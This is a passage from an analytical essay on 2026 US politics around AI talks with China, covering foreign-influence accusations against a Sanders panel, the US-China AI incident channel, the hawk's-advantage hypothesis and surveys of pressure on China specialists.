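On 18 May a Washington think tank, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, turned the complaints into a paper that investigators might use. *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) begins its introduction with the Sanders panel, which it calls "the culmination of an influence campaign". Sam Lyman, who wrote the paper, had been Bessent's chief speechwriter and had earlier worked for a company that builds digital-asset and AI infrastructure. The institute campaigns for more American computing capacity. Lyman therefore had a side in the dispute over data centres, but most of his sources are public and can be checked.

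Lyman describes three channels of foreign influence, the first of which is state media. Chinese outlets such as China Daily and the broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for rising American electricity prices, while the Chinese government was paying up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres. That contrast is awkward for Beijing, but the outlets published the articles openly under their own names, and Americans already knew what they were paying for electricity.

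The second channel has the most substance. Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai, gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, according to a Fox News review that Lyman cites. A 2023 New York Times investigation found that groups in Singham's network closely followed Chinese government positions. One of them, Tricontinental, has opposed American chip restrictions since 2021. CodePink, which also received his money, campaigns against data centres. It is reasonable to ask who directs this work and whether the groups should disclose more about it.

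The third channel is European money, chiefly from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and from the Oak Foundation, which a British billionaire set up. In the clearest example, Wyss's foundation gave $1,255,000 in 2024 to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform. In December 2025 that group was among more than 230 organisations that signed a letter demanding a moratorium on data centres. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill 107 days later, and Lyman thinks this speed suggests coordination. It probably does, in the sense that campaigners lobby legislators to introduce bills, but it does not suggest that China was involved.

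Lyman says six foreign-linked charitable bodies have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. The report's figure for groups that oppose data centres is $39 million for twelve organisations, about 2 per cent as much, and it comes from a different study. The organisations may have spent much of the $39 million on other causes.

The evidence is thinnest where Lyman discusses the panel, as a comparison with the transcript and the calendar shows.

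| Lyman's claim about the panel | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| It was the "culmination" of a foreign influence campaign | Lyman cites no message, payment or go-between connecting the campaign to the invitation |
| Xue criticised US chip controls on CGTN "less than three months" earlier | The interview aired on 20 February 2025, fourteen months earlier |
| Xue repeated his position on export controls at the Capitol | The transcript contains no mention of export controls by Xue or Zeng |
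| The guests came to advise America on slowing its AI construction | Neither mentioned data centres, though Zeng supported stopping superintelligence |

The wrong date makes the interview look like preparation for the panel. Elsewhere in his report Lyman gives the gap as two months, so he seems to have mistaken the year. He also writes that Xue called the controls "counterproductive", but in the passage he quotes, that word comes from CGTN's summary of the interview.

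Lyman documents that Xue and Zeng have often appeared in Chinese state media. Zeng has written for China Daily in support of "a community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi's favourite slogans. An American host should know this about a guest. But these appearances are poor evidence of a secret plan, because Chinese academics who want a large audience have few alternatives to state media. None of the appearances Lyman describes was about American data centres.

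A simpler explanation for their place on the panel is that both were prominent Chinese experts on AI risk and had backed the same statement on superintelligence as Tegmark. Sanders may have found them through Tegmark or another scientist, though the public record does not establish this either.

Lyman partly concedes the point in his conclusion, where he leaves it to the tax authorities, the intelligence agencies and enforcers of foreign-agent law to determine whether the three channels "formally coordinate". Unless someone has established that they do, nobody can yet know that the panel was the campaign's culmination.

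Lyman also accepts that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate over AI safety. Until then, he writes, an honest American conversation requires "filtering any foreign influence". Washington could hardly prepare for such negotiations without hearing what Chinese experts think, and Lyman does not explain how their views would get past the filter. He was writing only days after Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue.

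### From a think tank to the Justice Department

Members of Congress soon took up the report. On 4 June three senior Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led by its chairman, Brett Guthrie, wrote to the FBI director and the White House's science advisers. They said evidence "strongly suggests" that foreign campaigns were targeting American AI development, and asked for a briefing by 18 June on what the administration was doing about it. Their sources included Lyman's report and another by Power the Future, a group that opposes environmental campaigners.

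These reports showed funding relationships, similar messages and what their writers regarded as shared ideology. Portuondo (2026) pointed out in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* that they did not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns. Food & Water Watch, which organised the December letter, called the accusations "disingenuous attacks" and said people opposed data centres because of energy bills, water use and pollution. Opposition had grown in both Republican and Democratic areas.

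Reporters asked Trump the same day whether he worried that China was funding the movement. "No, I'm not worried about it," he said. "We had a great meeting with China." He added that each country does things to the other. Guthrie was asking Trump's administration to treat such funding as a serious threat, but Trump had just dismissed the concern.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche on 10 June. The letter, which appears in his office's *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), names Sanders and describes the panel in the same paragraph as the foreign donations. It notes that one guest came from Tsinghua University, which hosts defence research laboratories. Cotton then notes that nobody in the network has been charged under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people to register if they act politically in the United States for foreign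 principals. He ends by asking for a full investigation "into these matters".

Cotton does not accuse Sanders of breaking the law. FARA applies only when someone has a relationship with a foreign principal, such as acting at its request or under its direction. An American who independently reaches the same conclusion as Beijing has no duty to register. To show that FARA covers the panel, investigators would need evidence that someone arranged it on China's behalf, and neither Cotton nor Lyman offers any. Yet a reader of the letter could easily conclude that a senator's public event was part of a possible crime.

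Cotton also stated one claim more strongly in his letter than the report had. Lyman cites a Delhi Police chargesheet that described the Chinese government as the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. A chargesheet contains police accusations, which a court may reject. Cotton wrote that "various investigations have found" the same thing. Nomani (2026) reports in *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* that neither Sanders nor the two Chinese guests responded when Fox News asked for comment.

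Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House Republicans sent Blanche the third letter on 21 July (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). They did not mention Sanders or his panel. They asked the department to look for violations of disclosure law by "foreign-linked" organisations, including failures to register under FARA. They also asked whether "any organizations" engaged in public advocacy on AI infrastructure or export controls should register. If officials took that wording literally, they might question groups with no foreign connection.

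By then the Justice Department had reportedly begun to act against Singham. A grand jury was investigating his funding of left-wing groups, according to a Fox News report of 29 June cited in the letter from Rep. Gooden's office. This was the most serious development known as of December 2026, but it concerned Singham's money. Documents and witnesses can answer the question that the House members and Cotton raised about his network, but the answer will reveal little about Xue and Zeng unless investigators find that Singham or his groups helped to arrange their appearance.

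### What OpenAI found

On the day Cotton sent his letter, OpenAI published much better evidence of a Chinese influence operation. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, that OpenAI had banned.

Users in the first group wrote their instructions in simplified Chinese and asked for social media posts in English and Chinese. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds and criticised data centres on several platforms, according to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). The second group produced short comments and political cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy. Its users also asked for help editing work reports and designing systems to monitor social media, according to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026). Since they filed work reports about their posts,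 they were probably posting as part of a job, but this does not show who employed them.

OpenAI could show deception directly because it could see the instructions that produced the posts, while Lyman had to infer a campaign from published articles, grants and dates. OpenAI's findings lend some support to his suspicions about data centres, but they do not connect the covert posts to Sanders's panel, where the speakers used their real names and Sanders announced their official roles.

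OpenAI said the data-centre posts reached few people, and Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that neither operation appeared to have been effective. OpenAI's account is more believable because the company, which has a strong commercial interest in data centres, might have gained from portraying their opponents as victims of Chinese propaganda. But it could measure only what it could trace, and other operations may use Chinese models that it cannot monitor.

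Gooden and his colleagues cited OpenAI's findings together with Lyman's report, as if each strengthened the other. They do a little on data centres, but local opposition to the centres was already large. A few posts that hardly anyone read cannot explain the town and county moratoriums, of which Lyman himself counts at least 54 by May.

Sanders kept trying to persuade his colleagues. He arranged a private, bipartisan briefing on AI risk for senators on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The announced speakers were Tegmark, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. This time, none of them was from a Chinese institution.

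## Why did the Trump administration's own AI talks draw a different response?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Sanders for consulting Chinese scientists, then announced about two weeks later that the administration would talk to Beijing about AI. Hardly anyone called Bessent naive. Members of both parties attacked President Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping that year, sometimes fiercely, but mostly over chip sales, the treatment of Taiwan and the honours Trump gave Xi.

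### Bessent becomes a negotiator

AI had barely come up in Trump's earlier diplomacy with Xi. When the two met in South Korea in October 2025, China suggested cooperating on AI, but the presidents did not discuss it in depth and nothing followed, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). By early May 2026, Bessent was suggesting that AI might come up in Beijing.

American companies had meanwhile built models that were much better at hacking. The Carnegie Endowment noted that two of them, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent had warned that criminals or others could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. As Treasury secretary, he had good reason to worry about such attacks, whether or not he believed that AI might destroy humanity.

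Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue. Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the three "most important achievements" of the trip, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He said they would aim to keep powerful models from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminal gangs. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took eighteen weeks to start.

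Bessent nearly always mentioned America's lead when he mentioned the talks. In May he called the two countries "AI superpowers" but insisted that the United States was "the undisputed leader in the world", Semafor reported. In September he told Axios that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). His remarks imply that a country in the lead can discuss dangers without looking weak.

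This is a reasonable answer to the charge of appeasement, since the country that is ahead has less need to make concessions to secure its rival's restraint, but it also has more to lose if its experts reveal too much. Trump drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said on 26 September, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

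Bessent's complaint about Sanders was that foreigners should not instruct Americans on regulation or set the global standard. That is compatible with wanting American officials to discuss accidents with Chinese officials, so he did not necessarily contradict himself by negotiating. But in November he began talking about exchanging safety methods, which made his position harder to distinguish from that of the people he had criticised.

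### The incident alert proposal

On 20 September, Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. JPMorgan lent them its headquarters because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown Manhattan.

Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to Associated Press' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented the idea as a communication channel rather than a treaty, and that Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on chips and chip-making equipment.

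The exclusion ruled out an open exchange of chips for safety promises in those talks. But the same four men were also negotiating tariffs, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. Washington could still have eased a restriction to keep the overall relationship friendly, without anyone mentioning AI safety. The Geneva delegation in 2024 had only AI on its agenda, which made such a bargain somewhat less likely.

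Beijing did not immediately accept the proposal. Li called the talks "not bad", and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Trump had not approved the plan either. The day after the New York meeting, *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026) reported that he would make the decision himself.

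Trump's public remarks that week showed little enthusiasm. Before meeting Xi on 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Xi then stood beside him at the White House and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg thought the administration's public posture and private diplomacy were not fully consistent.

The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel late on 25 September, and Beijing confirmed them the next day. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House had not defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other. An American official could therefore accuse Beijing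 of hiding a serious accident, and Beijing could reply that the accident did not count as an incident.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which the two governments already disagree about what to call the subject. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". A similar disagreement over the word "incident" would be harmful, though this one is not.

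Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, tried to reassure hawks that the administration shared their fear of the talks leading to something larger. He wrote that the administration was committed to dialogue but that this dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bessent's objection to Sanders's guests was similar.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Bessent described a wider agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He said the two governments expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems.

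Exchanging testing practices falls somewhere between the positions of Biden's officials, who had ruled out technical collaboration on the most advanced AI, and Sanders, who wanted scientists to share technical information. It could mean comparing procedures that companies have already published, or revealing how an American company finds dangerous abilities in its models. Revealing those methods would raise the worry about losing technology that critics have drawn from the Westinghouse case.

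On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations can rent. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. They held hands and briefly hugged but left their disputes over chips unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new restrictions as a test of the truce between the two countries.

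Back in Washington, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In a single interview, according to AsiaOne, he first referred to "any military decisions" and then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but the second might not.

This agreement allows the closest comparison between the responses to Biden and Trump. Trump's agreement, as Bessent describes it, covers many of the same issues as the military AI deal that Biden was rumoured to be planning in November 2023, and it is no easier to verify. Yet it is hard to find hawks attacking it as they attacked the rumoured deal.

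The comparison isn't perfect. In 2023, Fox News sought reactions to the rumour, whereas the Shenzhen agreement competed for attention with Trump's new chip restrictions and a spying scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. The restrictions also gave hawks something to be pleased about. More criticism may come, since the two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Who objected, and to what

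Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a well-known China hawk, had an early opportunity to attack the talks. Four days after the Beijing summit, he was asked before an audience in Washington how the United States should approach the talks, and he answered by talking about chips. In The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China* (2026), he compares selling AI chips to selling fighter jets and says that each chip sold to China is like "a little Chinese hacker".

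Mast had a recent export decision to object to. While Trump was in Beijing, Washington reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip that the Biden administration's rules had kept out of China. The clearance is unlikely to have been a concession for the AI dialogue, because Trump had announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, five months before the two governments agreed to the dialogue.

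The Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, did discuss AI safety. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) advised American officials to doubt that guardrails they could not verify or enforce would change Chinese behaviour, and urged Trump to reject any deal that weakened chip controls. As evidence that Beijing was not keeping its promises from the May summit, he cited slow purchases of American soybeans and a troubled order for Boeing aircraft.

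Hawks made essentially the same objections to Biden's talks, arguing that Beijing breaks promises and wants chips. But Harding presented his as advice to a president who might get a good deal, and he did not suggest that anyone in the administration had been fooled.

Other Republicans were far harsher about Xi's visit in September. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he would have advised against such a "lavish welcome" and reminded Trump that Xi was a "brutal, unelected, and oppressive dictator". The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party released a video calling Xi the world's biggest opponent of freedom. Mitch McConnell and three other Republican senators pressed the administration over delayed arms sales to Taiwan, according to ABC News' *Trump is giving China's Xi a warm welcome* (2026). But Wicker also said he hoped for some progress on AI.

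Some hawks did criticise Trump's judgment, but they did not treat the AI dialogue as the main problem. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, who had objected after the Sanders panel to Americans "partnering" with foreign adversaries, also warned Trump before the Beijing summit. In *Trump Needs to Avoid Repeating Biden’s Mistake* (Sobolik, 2026), he stressed how much Chinese leaders wanted concessions on Taiwan.

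Some conservatives supported the talks. In May, a column on Townhall (2026), the site that had accused Sanders of "AI surrender", argued that a threat to both countries could sustain an agreement even without trust. It proposed that the presidents acknowledge the shared danger in one sentence and each appoint an official to work on it. Max Tegmark had made much the same point about trust at the Sanders panel two weeks earlier.

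The column dismissed the 2024 talks as a failure "because there was no leverage". That complaint is strange because the Biden administration was withholding better chips from China than Trump was when the column appeared. Trump may have had other kinds of leverage, but the columnist seems to have given him credit for strength that Biden would not have been given.

Democrats made the loudest accusations about AI. On 23 September, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls". He said Trump was handing China the technology to win the AI race, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Nvidia's chief executive kept away from the negotiations. A White House spokesman replied that Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while technology flowed overseas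 under Biden.

Schumer was in effect accusing Trump of appeasement. The charge has some basis, since the administration had loosened controls. But Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, so China had not received many of the chips by then. Schumer also had no evidence that Trump traded the chips for promises about AI safety.

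Many Democrats wanted more from the AI talks. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump supporting the dialogue and asking for a formal agreement with technical means of checking compliance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Senator Bernie Sanders had already welcomed the talks in May, and his office said in a statement that he wanted them to lead towards a treaty banning superintelligence. Many of Trump's opponents would therefore have attacked him for refusing to talk.

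Senator Richard Blumenthal was an exception among Democrats in distrusting the AI dialogue itself. Analysts outside Congress were also divided. ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* described the May summit as largely empty and suggested that Xi was withholding concessions until September, when Trump would most need a success before the midterm elections. By that account, Xi could outplay Trump, and the AI dialogue was the only real leverage Trump had brought.

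The most prominent attacks on the three targets compare as follows.

| | Biden, 2023–24 | Sanders, 2026 | Trump administration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main critics | Republicans and hawkish analysts | Republicans and conservative columnists, with a few others | Democrats on chips; Republican hawks on Xi, Taiwan and chips |
| Main worry about AI | Promises that only America would keep | Chinese influence and a slower American industry | Chips that help China catch up |
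| Typical wording | "foolish", "ceded a strategic advantage" | "useful idiot", "surrender" | "negotiated away our export controls" |
| Attacks on loyalty | Rare | Several | Rare |
| What critics asked for | No deal, or a verifiable one | In Senator Cotton's case, a Justice Department investigation | Tighter export controls, set by law |

Nobody appears to have counted these attacks systematically. The September visit probably drew more criticism than the Geneva talks because it was a state visit with a dinner and three days of television coverage. Reed (2026), in *Lawmakers raise concerns about China as Trump hosts Chinese President Xi*, reports that members of both parties asked what the visit had achieved. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) lists AI as one of several disputed subjects, along with trade, religious freedom and the repression of Beijing's critics abroad.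 A simple count of hostile articles would therefore make Trump's AI talks look more controversial than they were.

Tom Cotton's behaviour illustrates the contrast in tone. In June he included Sanders's panel in his request for a Justice Department investigation. By September he was sponsoring a bill, with strong support in both parties, to require location tracking on advanced chips. The bill would limit what the administration could let China have, but it contained no accusation that anyone was serving Beijing.

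### The hawk's advantage

Political scientists have a hypothesis that may explain this difference. Called the hawk's advantage, it holds that leaders known as hawks face less political backlash for conciliatory steps than leaders known as doves. People often express it by saying that only Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have gone to China in 1972. The Heritage Foundation's Michael Pillsbury compared Trump's Beijing summit to Nixon's visit and called it a "stunning victory", according to Chang (2026) in *Trump and Xi*.

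Kenneth Schultz's *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005) uses a mathematical model to examine why a hawk might have this advantage. In the model, a government must decide whether to make a cooperative gesture without knowing whether its rival will return it or exploit it. Voters then decide whether to keep the government. If the rival exploits the gesture, voters want someone tough in office, which hurts a dove but lets a hawk argue that he is the person they need. The advantage could therefore arise among sensible voters, though the model does not measure how large it is in practice.

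Voters can also learn something from a hawk's decision to talk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a president faces 200 chances to open talks with a rival, and talks would be worthwhile in 100 of them. A hawk opens talks in 60 of the worthwhile cases and 10 of the others, while a dove opens them in 90 and 60, respectively.

| | Good cases in which talks open | Bad cases in which talks open | Chance that talks are worthwhile |
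|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 60 | 10 | 60 out of 70, or 86 per cent |
| Dove | 90 | 60 | 90 out of 150, or 60 per cent |
| Hawk who also wants a trade deal | 60 | 50 | 60 out of 110, or 55 per cent |

In this example, a voter who knows only that talks have opened should be much more confident that they are a good idea if a hawk opened them, because the hawk is less likely to agree to talks when they are a bad idea. He is not a better negotiator, and he misses 40 good opportunities.

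The third row shows how he could lose the advantage. If voters suspect he is talking because he needs a trade deal before an election, his decision is much weaker evidence that talks are wise. In this example, he ends up slightly less reassuring than the dove. Critics who thought Trump wanted a quick success before the midterms had a similar reason to discount his reputation.

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the hypothesis with a survey experiment on Americans. Respondents read about a fictional president who faced a dispute with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly varied whether he had a reputation as a hawk or a dove and whether he tried to conciliate China. Because of this randomization, any consistent difference between the groups' responses should come from what they read about him.

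They found that hawks were better placed politically to make a conciliatory move. People had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, as in the numerical example, and were more likely to regard a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. The hawk's advantage persisted whether the effort succeeded or failed, which fits Schultz's argument that hawks are partly protected against failure.

This is good evidence about how ordinary people react to a short story about a stranger, but weaker evidence about Trump, whom Americans already knew well, and about the politicians and columnists who accuse others of naivety. A member of Congress may privately think a policy is sensible and still attack it because it is the other party's.

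The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue that a dovish president seeking an arms control treaty has to concede more to win those votes, for instance by promising hawks extra defence spending. They call these extra concessions a ratification premium.

Two treaties with Russia illustrate the idea. In 2003 the Senate approved President George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty, which limited deployed nuclear warheads, by 95 votes to none. That was 31 more votes than the treaty needed. In 2010 the Senate approved President Barack Obama's New START treaty, which also limited warheads, by 71 votes to 26. That was 6 more than it needed. While seeking Republican support, Obama's administration had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex.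 Senator Jon Kyl, the Republican who had pressed hardest for the money, still voted against the treaty.

The difference is more striking because Obama's treaty, New START, provided for inspections, while the Moscow Treaty had no verification rules of its own. If senators had cared only about whether Russia could cheat, New START should have been easier to approve. Something similar may have happened with AI, where hawks complained about unverifiable promises more loudly under Biden than under Trump.

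However, these votes do not prove that senators trusted Bush more because he was a hawk. Democrats in 2003 generally favoured arms control and had little reason to oppose a treaty that reduced warheads. Many Republicans in 2010 disliked both arms control and Obama. A Republican president can often count on some Republicans out of loyalty and many Democrats because they agree with the policy, while a Democratic president has to persuade Republicans who have neither motive. Trump had the same advantage in 2026, when Cantwell and her colleagues backed his talks.

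A reputation as a hawk also does not prevent all attacks. Representative John Ashbrook, an Ohio Republican, ran against Nixon in the 1972 primaries partly because of the opening to China, and won about a tenth of the vote in New Hampshire. A conservative activist called Reagan a useful idiot for signing a missile treaty with Moscow. The hypothesis is only that hawks suffer less political damage than others would, and both presidents were able to withstand the damage.

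### Does it explain 2026?

Trump's record on China was only partly hawkish. He had imposed heavy tariffs on China and refused to slow American AI down, but he also praised his "very special relationship" with Xi, permitted H200 sales and called arms sales to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip". People who regarded him as a hawk might have trusted his talks for that reason, but Schumer and other critics who thought he was soft on China had no such reason.

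The Biden administration's Geneva talks in 2024 drew few attacks, as did Bessent's talks in 2026, so the hawk's advantage explains less than it seems to. The sharpest contrast is between the response to Sanders and the response to officials of both administrations, and the hawk's advantage is only one of several possible reasons for it.

Party loyalty is another possible explanation, though it cannot explain everything. Republican politicians may have gone easy on the talks because their own president was responsible for them, and they may have attacked Sanders because he was an opponent. Schumer's timing also fits a partisan explanation, since he wanted votes on export controls and Xi's visit was a good opportunity to press for them. However, the Republicans Wicker, Mast and McConnell criticised Trump on other aspects of China policy, and many Democrats supported his AI talks.

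The agenda may also have mattered. Bessent proposed notifying each other about accidents, which would not slow any American company down. Sanders wanted a moratorium on data centres at home and a treaty to ban superintelligence. Someone could support Bessent's proposal and oppose Sanders's without caring who made them. The agenda is a much weaker explanation for the different responses to Trump and Biden. Biden's officials had also refused to negotiate on export controls and had promised no agreements at all, and Bessent's later plan to exchange testing practices was, if anything, more ambitious than theirs.

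Fear of AI-enabled hacking grew a great deal between 2024 and 2026, and may have persuaded some hawks that talks served American security. By September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' meeting. This could help explain why Trump faced less criticism than Biden, but it can't explain why Sanders faced more than Trump, because Sanders's panel took place only two weeks before the Beijing summit, when Washington was already alarmed about the new models.

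Finally, presidents have the authority to negotiate with foreign governments, and senators do not. Administration officials can also consult the intelligence agencies, coordinate with allies and speak for the country. A critic might reasonably accept talks led by a Treasury secretary but find it inappropriate for a senator to host foreign experts in public. This would explain why both administrations were treated more gently, but not the difference between them.

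| Explanation | Why Trump might fare better than Biden | Why Trump might fare better than Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's advantage | Trump had a tougher reputation on China | Sanders was known as a dove |
| Party loyalty | Most China hawks in Congress were Republicans | Sanders opposed the president's party |
| Narrower agenda | Weak, since Biden's talks were also narrow | Sanders wanted to restrict AI development |
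| Alarm about hacking | New models appeared after 2024 | Weak, since the events were two weeks apart |
| Government or senator | No help, since both were governments | Only Trump could negotiate for the country |

Three cases are too few to tell the five explanations apart, especially when so many of the differences occur together. Trump was a Republican with a tough reputation, led a government, and acted after the new models had appeared. Sanders had no such reputation and did not lead a government. No Republican senator known as a China hawk hosted Chinese scientists in 2026, and no Democratic president negotiated with Beijing after the alarm about hacking began. Either case would have made a much more informative comparison.

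The hawk's advantage probably contributed, because the experiment found it in a dispute with China and the attacks broadly fit what it would predict. Its effect could be anything from slight to substantial. In Sanders's case, the difference between a government and a senator seems at least as important, because the Geneva talks drew little criticism even though hawks already distrusted the president at the time.

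A survey experiment on AI itself would be a better test. Researchers could describe the same incident alert system to everyone but randomly attribute it to a hawkish Republican president, a dovish Republican president, a hawkish Democrat or a dovish Democrat. They could add versions in which a senator proposed it. They would need roughly 400 people in each group to reliably detect a ten-point difference between two groups, so the four presidential versions alone would require about 1,600. It would also help to ask congressional staff the same questions, since they help write the letters and speeches where these accusations appear.

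## Does the charge deter people from taking part?

Researchers have documented fairly well that some American specialists speak more cautiously about China because they fear seeming naive or disloyal. It is much harder to tell whether the same fear keeps anyone away from talks with Chinese counterparts about AI, because the main studies dealt with China policy in general and asked people about their opinions and careers, not about invitations they had turned down.

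### How many people feel pressure?

The most useful study is *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024), by two political scientists at Harvard and Princeton. Between August and October 2023, they sent email invitations for a survey about China to 7,841 people who worked for or were affiliated with 102 American think tanks and similar organisations, and 495 people (6.3 per cent) completed it. They also interviewed 55 foreign policy professionals, most of whom specialised in East Asia.

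Cerny and Truex ended the survey by asking whether respondents, or people they worked with, had ever felt social pressure to take a particular line on US policy towards China. Of the 495 respondents, 108 said yes, 353 said no and 34 declined to answer.

The 34 refusals make only a small difference to the share reporting pressure, which is 21.8 per cent if they are included in the total and 23.4 per cent (108 of 461) if they are not. Even if all 34 had experienced pressure, the share would be 28.7 per cent.

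The wording of the question matters more, because it covered pressure in any direction, on colleagues as well as respondents. About 75 people described what had happened, and 60 of them described pressure to be more hawkish or more critical of China. The rest described pressure to be milder or did not make the direction clear. Another 33 or so reported pressure but did not describe it. Depending on what they had in mind, between 12 and 19 per cent of all respondents knew of pressure to sound tougher, which is less than the "roughly one fourth" in Cerny and Truex's abstract. Several people at the same think tank may also have been thinking of the same colleague.

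The pressure people described often resembled what critics say about engagers. A senior colleague had warned one respondent not to look like a "panda-hugger". Another respondent had pointed out at a roundtable that China worries about the American military, and former officers treated this as naive. A third said that anyone who made a balanced remark about China risked being told they must be in "Beijing's pocket".

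Only about one in sixteen of the people invited finished the survey. Pressure may look more common than it is if people with a grievance were keener to respond, or rarer if frightened people deleted the invitation. Only 31 respondents called themselves Republicans, or 56 counting those who leaned that way. The invitations came from the Carter Center, which a former Democratic president founded to promote peace, and this may have put off some conservatives. Cerny and Truex acknowledge that they are both Democrats with a public record of less confrontational views, and that this may have affected who would talk to them.

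### Do people say what they think?

In an experiment within the survey, Cerny and Truex told a random half of the respondents that their answers were anonymous and asked the other half to type in their names. If specialists feel they have to sound tough, those who gave their names should have given more hawkish answers.

Overall, people did not express harsher views of China when they gave their names. Those who gave their names were slightly more likely to call China an enemy, but the difference could easily have been chance. Cerny and Truex had expected junior staff to be the most affected but found no sign of it. Senior people were a little more affected, rating China about five points lower on a 100-point scale when they had given their names.

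The exception was the group who reported pressure, in which people who had given their names were more likely to call China an enemy, want rapid action to contain it, and favour defending Taiwan. The differences were roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale, which is large for a survey of this kind.

This finding is suggestive but fairly fragile. It rests on 108 people, and Cerny and Truex call the comparison exploratory. They also asked about pressure at the end, after half the respondents had typed in their names. If giving a name made some people less willing to admit to pressure, the named and anonymous members of this group may have differed from the start.

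The lack of an overall effect is also limited evidence, because respondents revealed their names only to the researchers. Someone might be frank with two academics and still be very careful in front of a congressional committee.

The study's most telling result may be that roughly 50 people seem to have left when the survey asked who they were. Random assignment should have made the two groups nearly equal, but the anonymous group ended with 273 people and the named group with about 222. Cerny and Truex think that people with warmer views of China were more likely to leave. Many people dislike giving their names to any survey, but these departures are the closest the study comes to direct evidence that specialists decline to take part in something because their names would be on it.

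### Who feels it most?

About 34 per cent of respondents in the quarter with the least confrontational views reported pressure, compared with 16 per cent in the quarter with the most confrontational views. Interviewees who called themselves China hawks generally said they felt free to speak their minds.

Women reported pressure more often than men, and Asian and Black respondents more often than white ones. Some of these comparisons are based on very small numbers, as only 15 respondents were Black and 44 were Asian. But the interviews showed a similar pattern. One interviewee said that being young, liberal and a woman created "a pressure to overcompensate by being more hawkish".

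The evidence on age is mixed. In interviews, younger people described the most pressure, while nearly all the senior people said they felt little because people in Washington had known their views for decades. In the survey, however, mid-career respondents were the most likely to report pressure. The two results are compatible if people start to notice the pressure when they begin competing for influential jobs.

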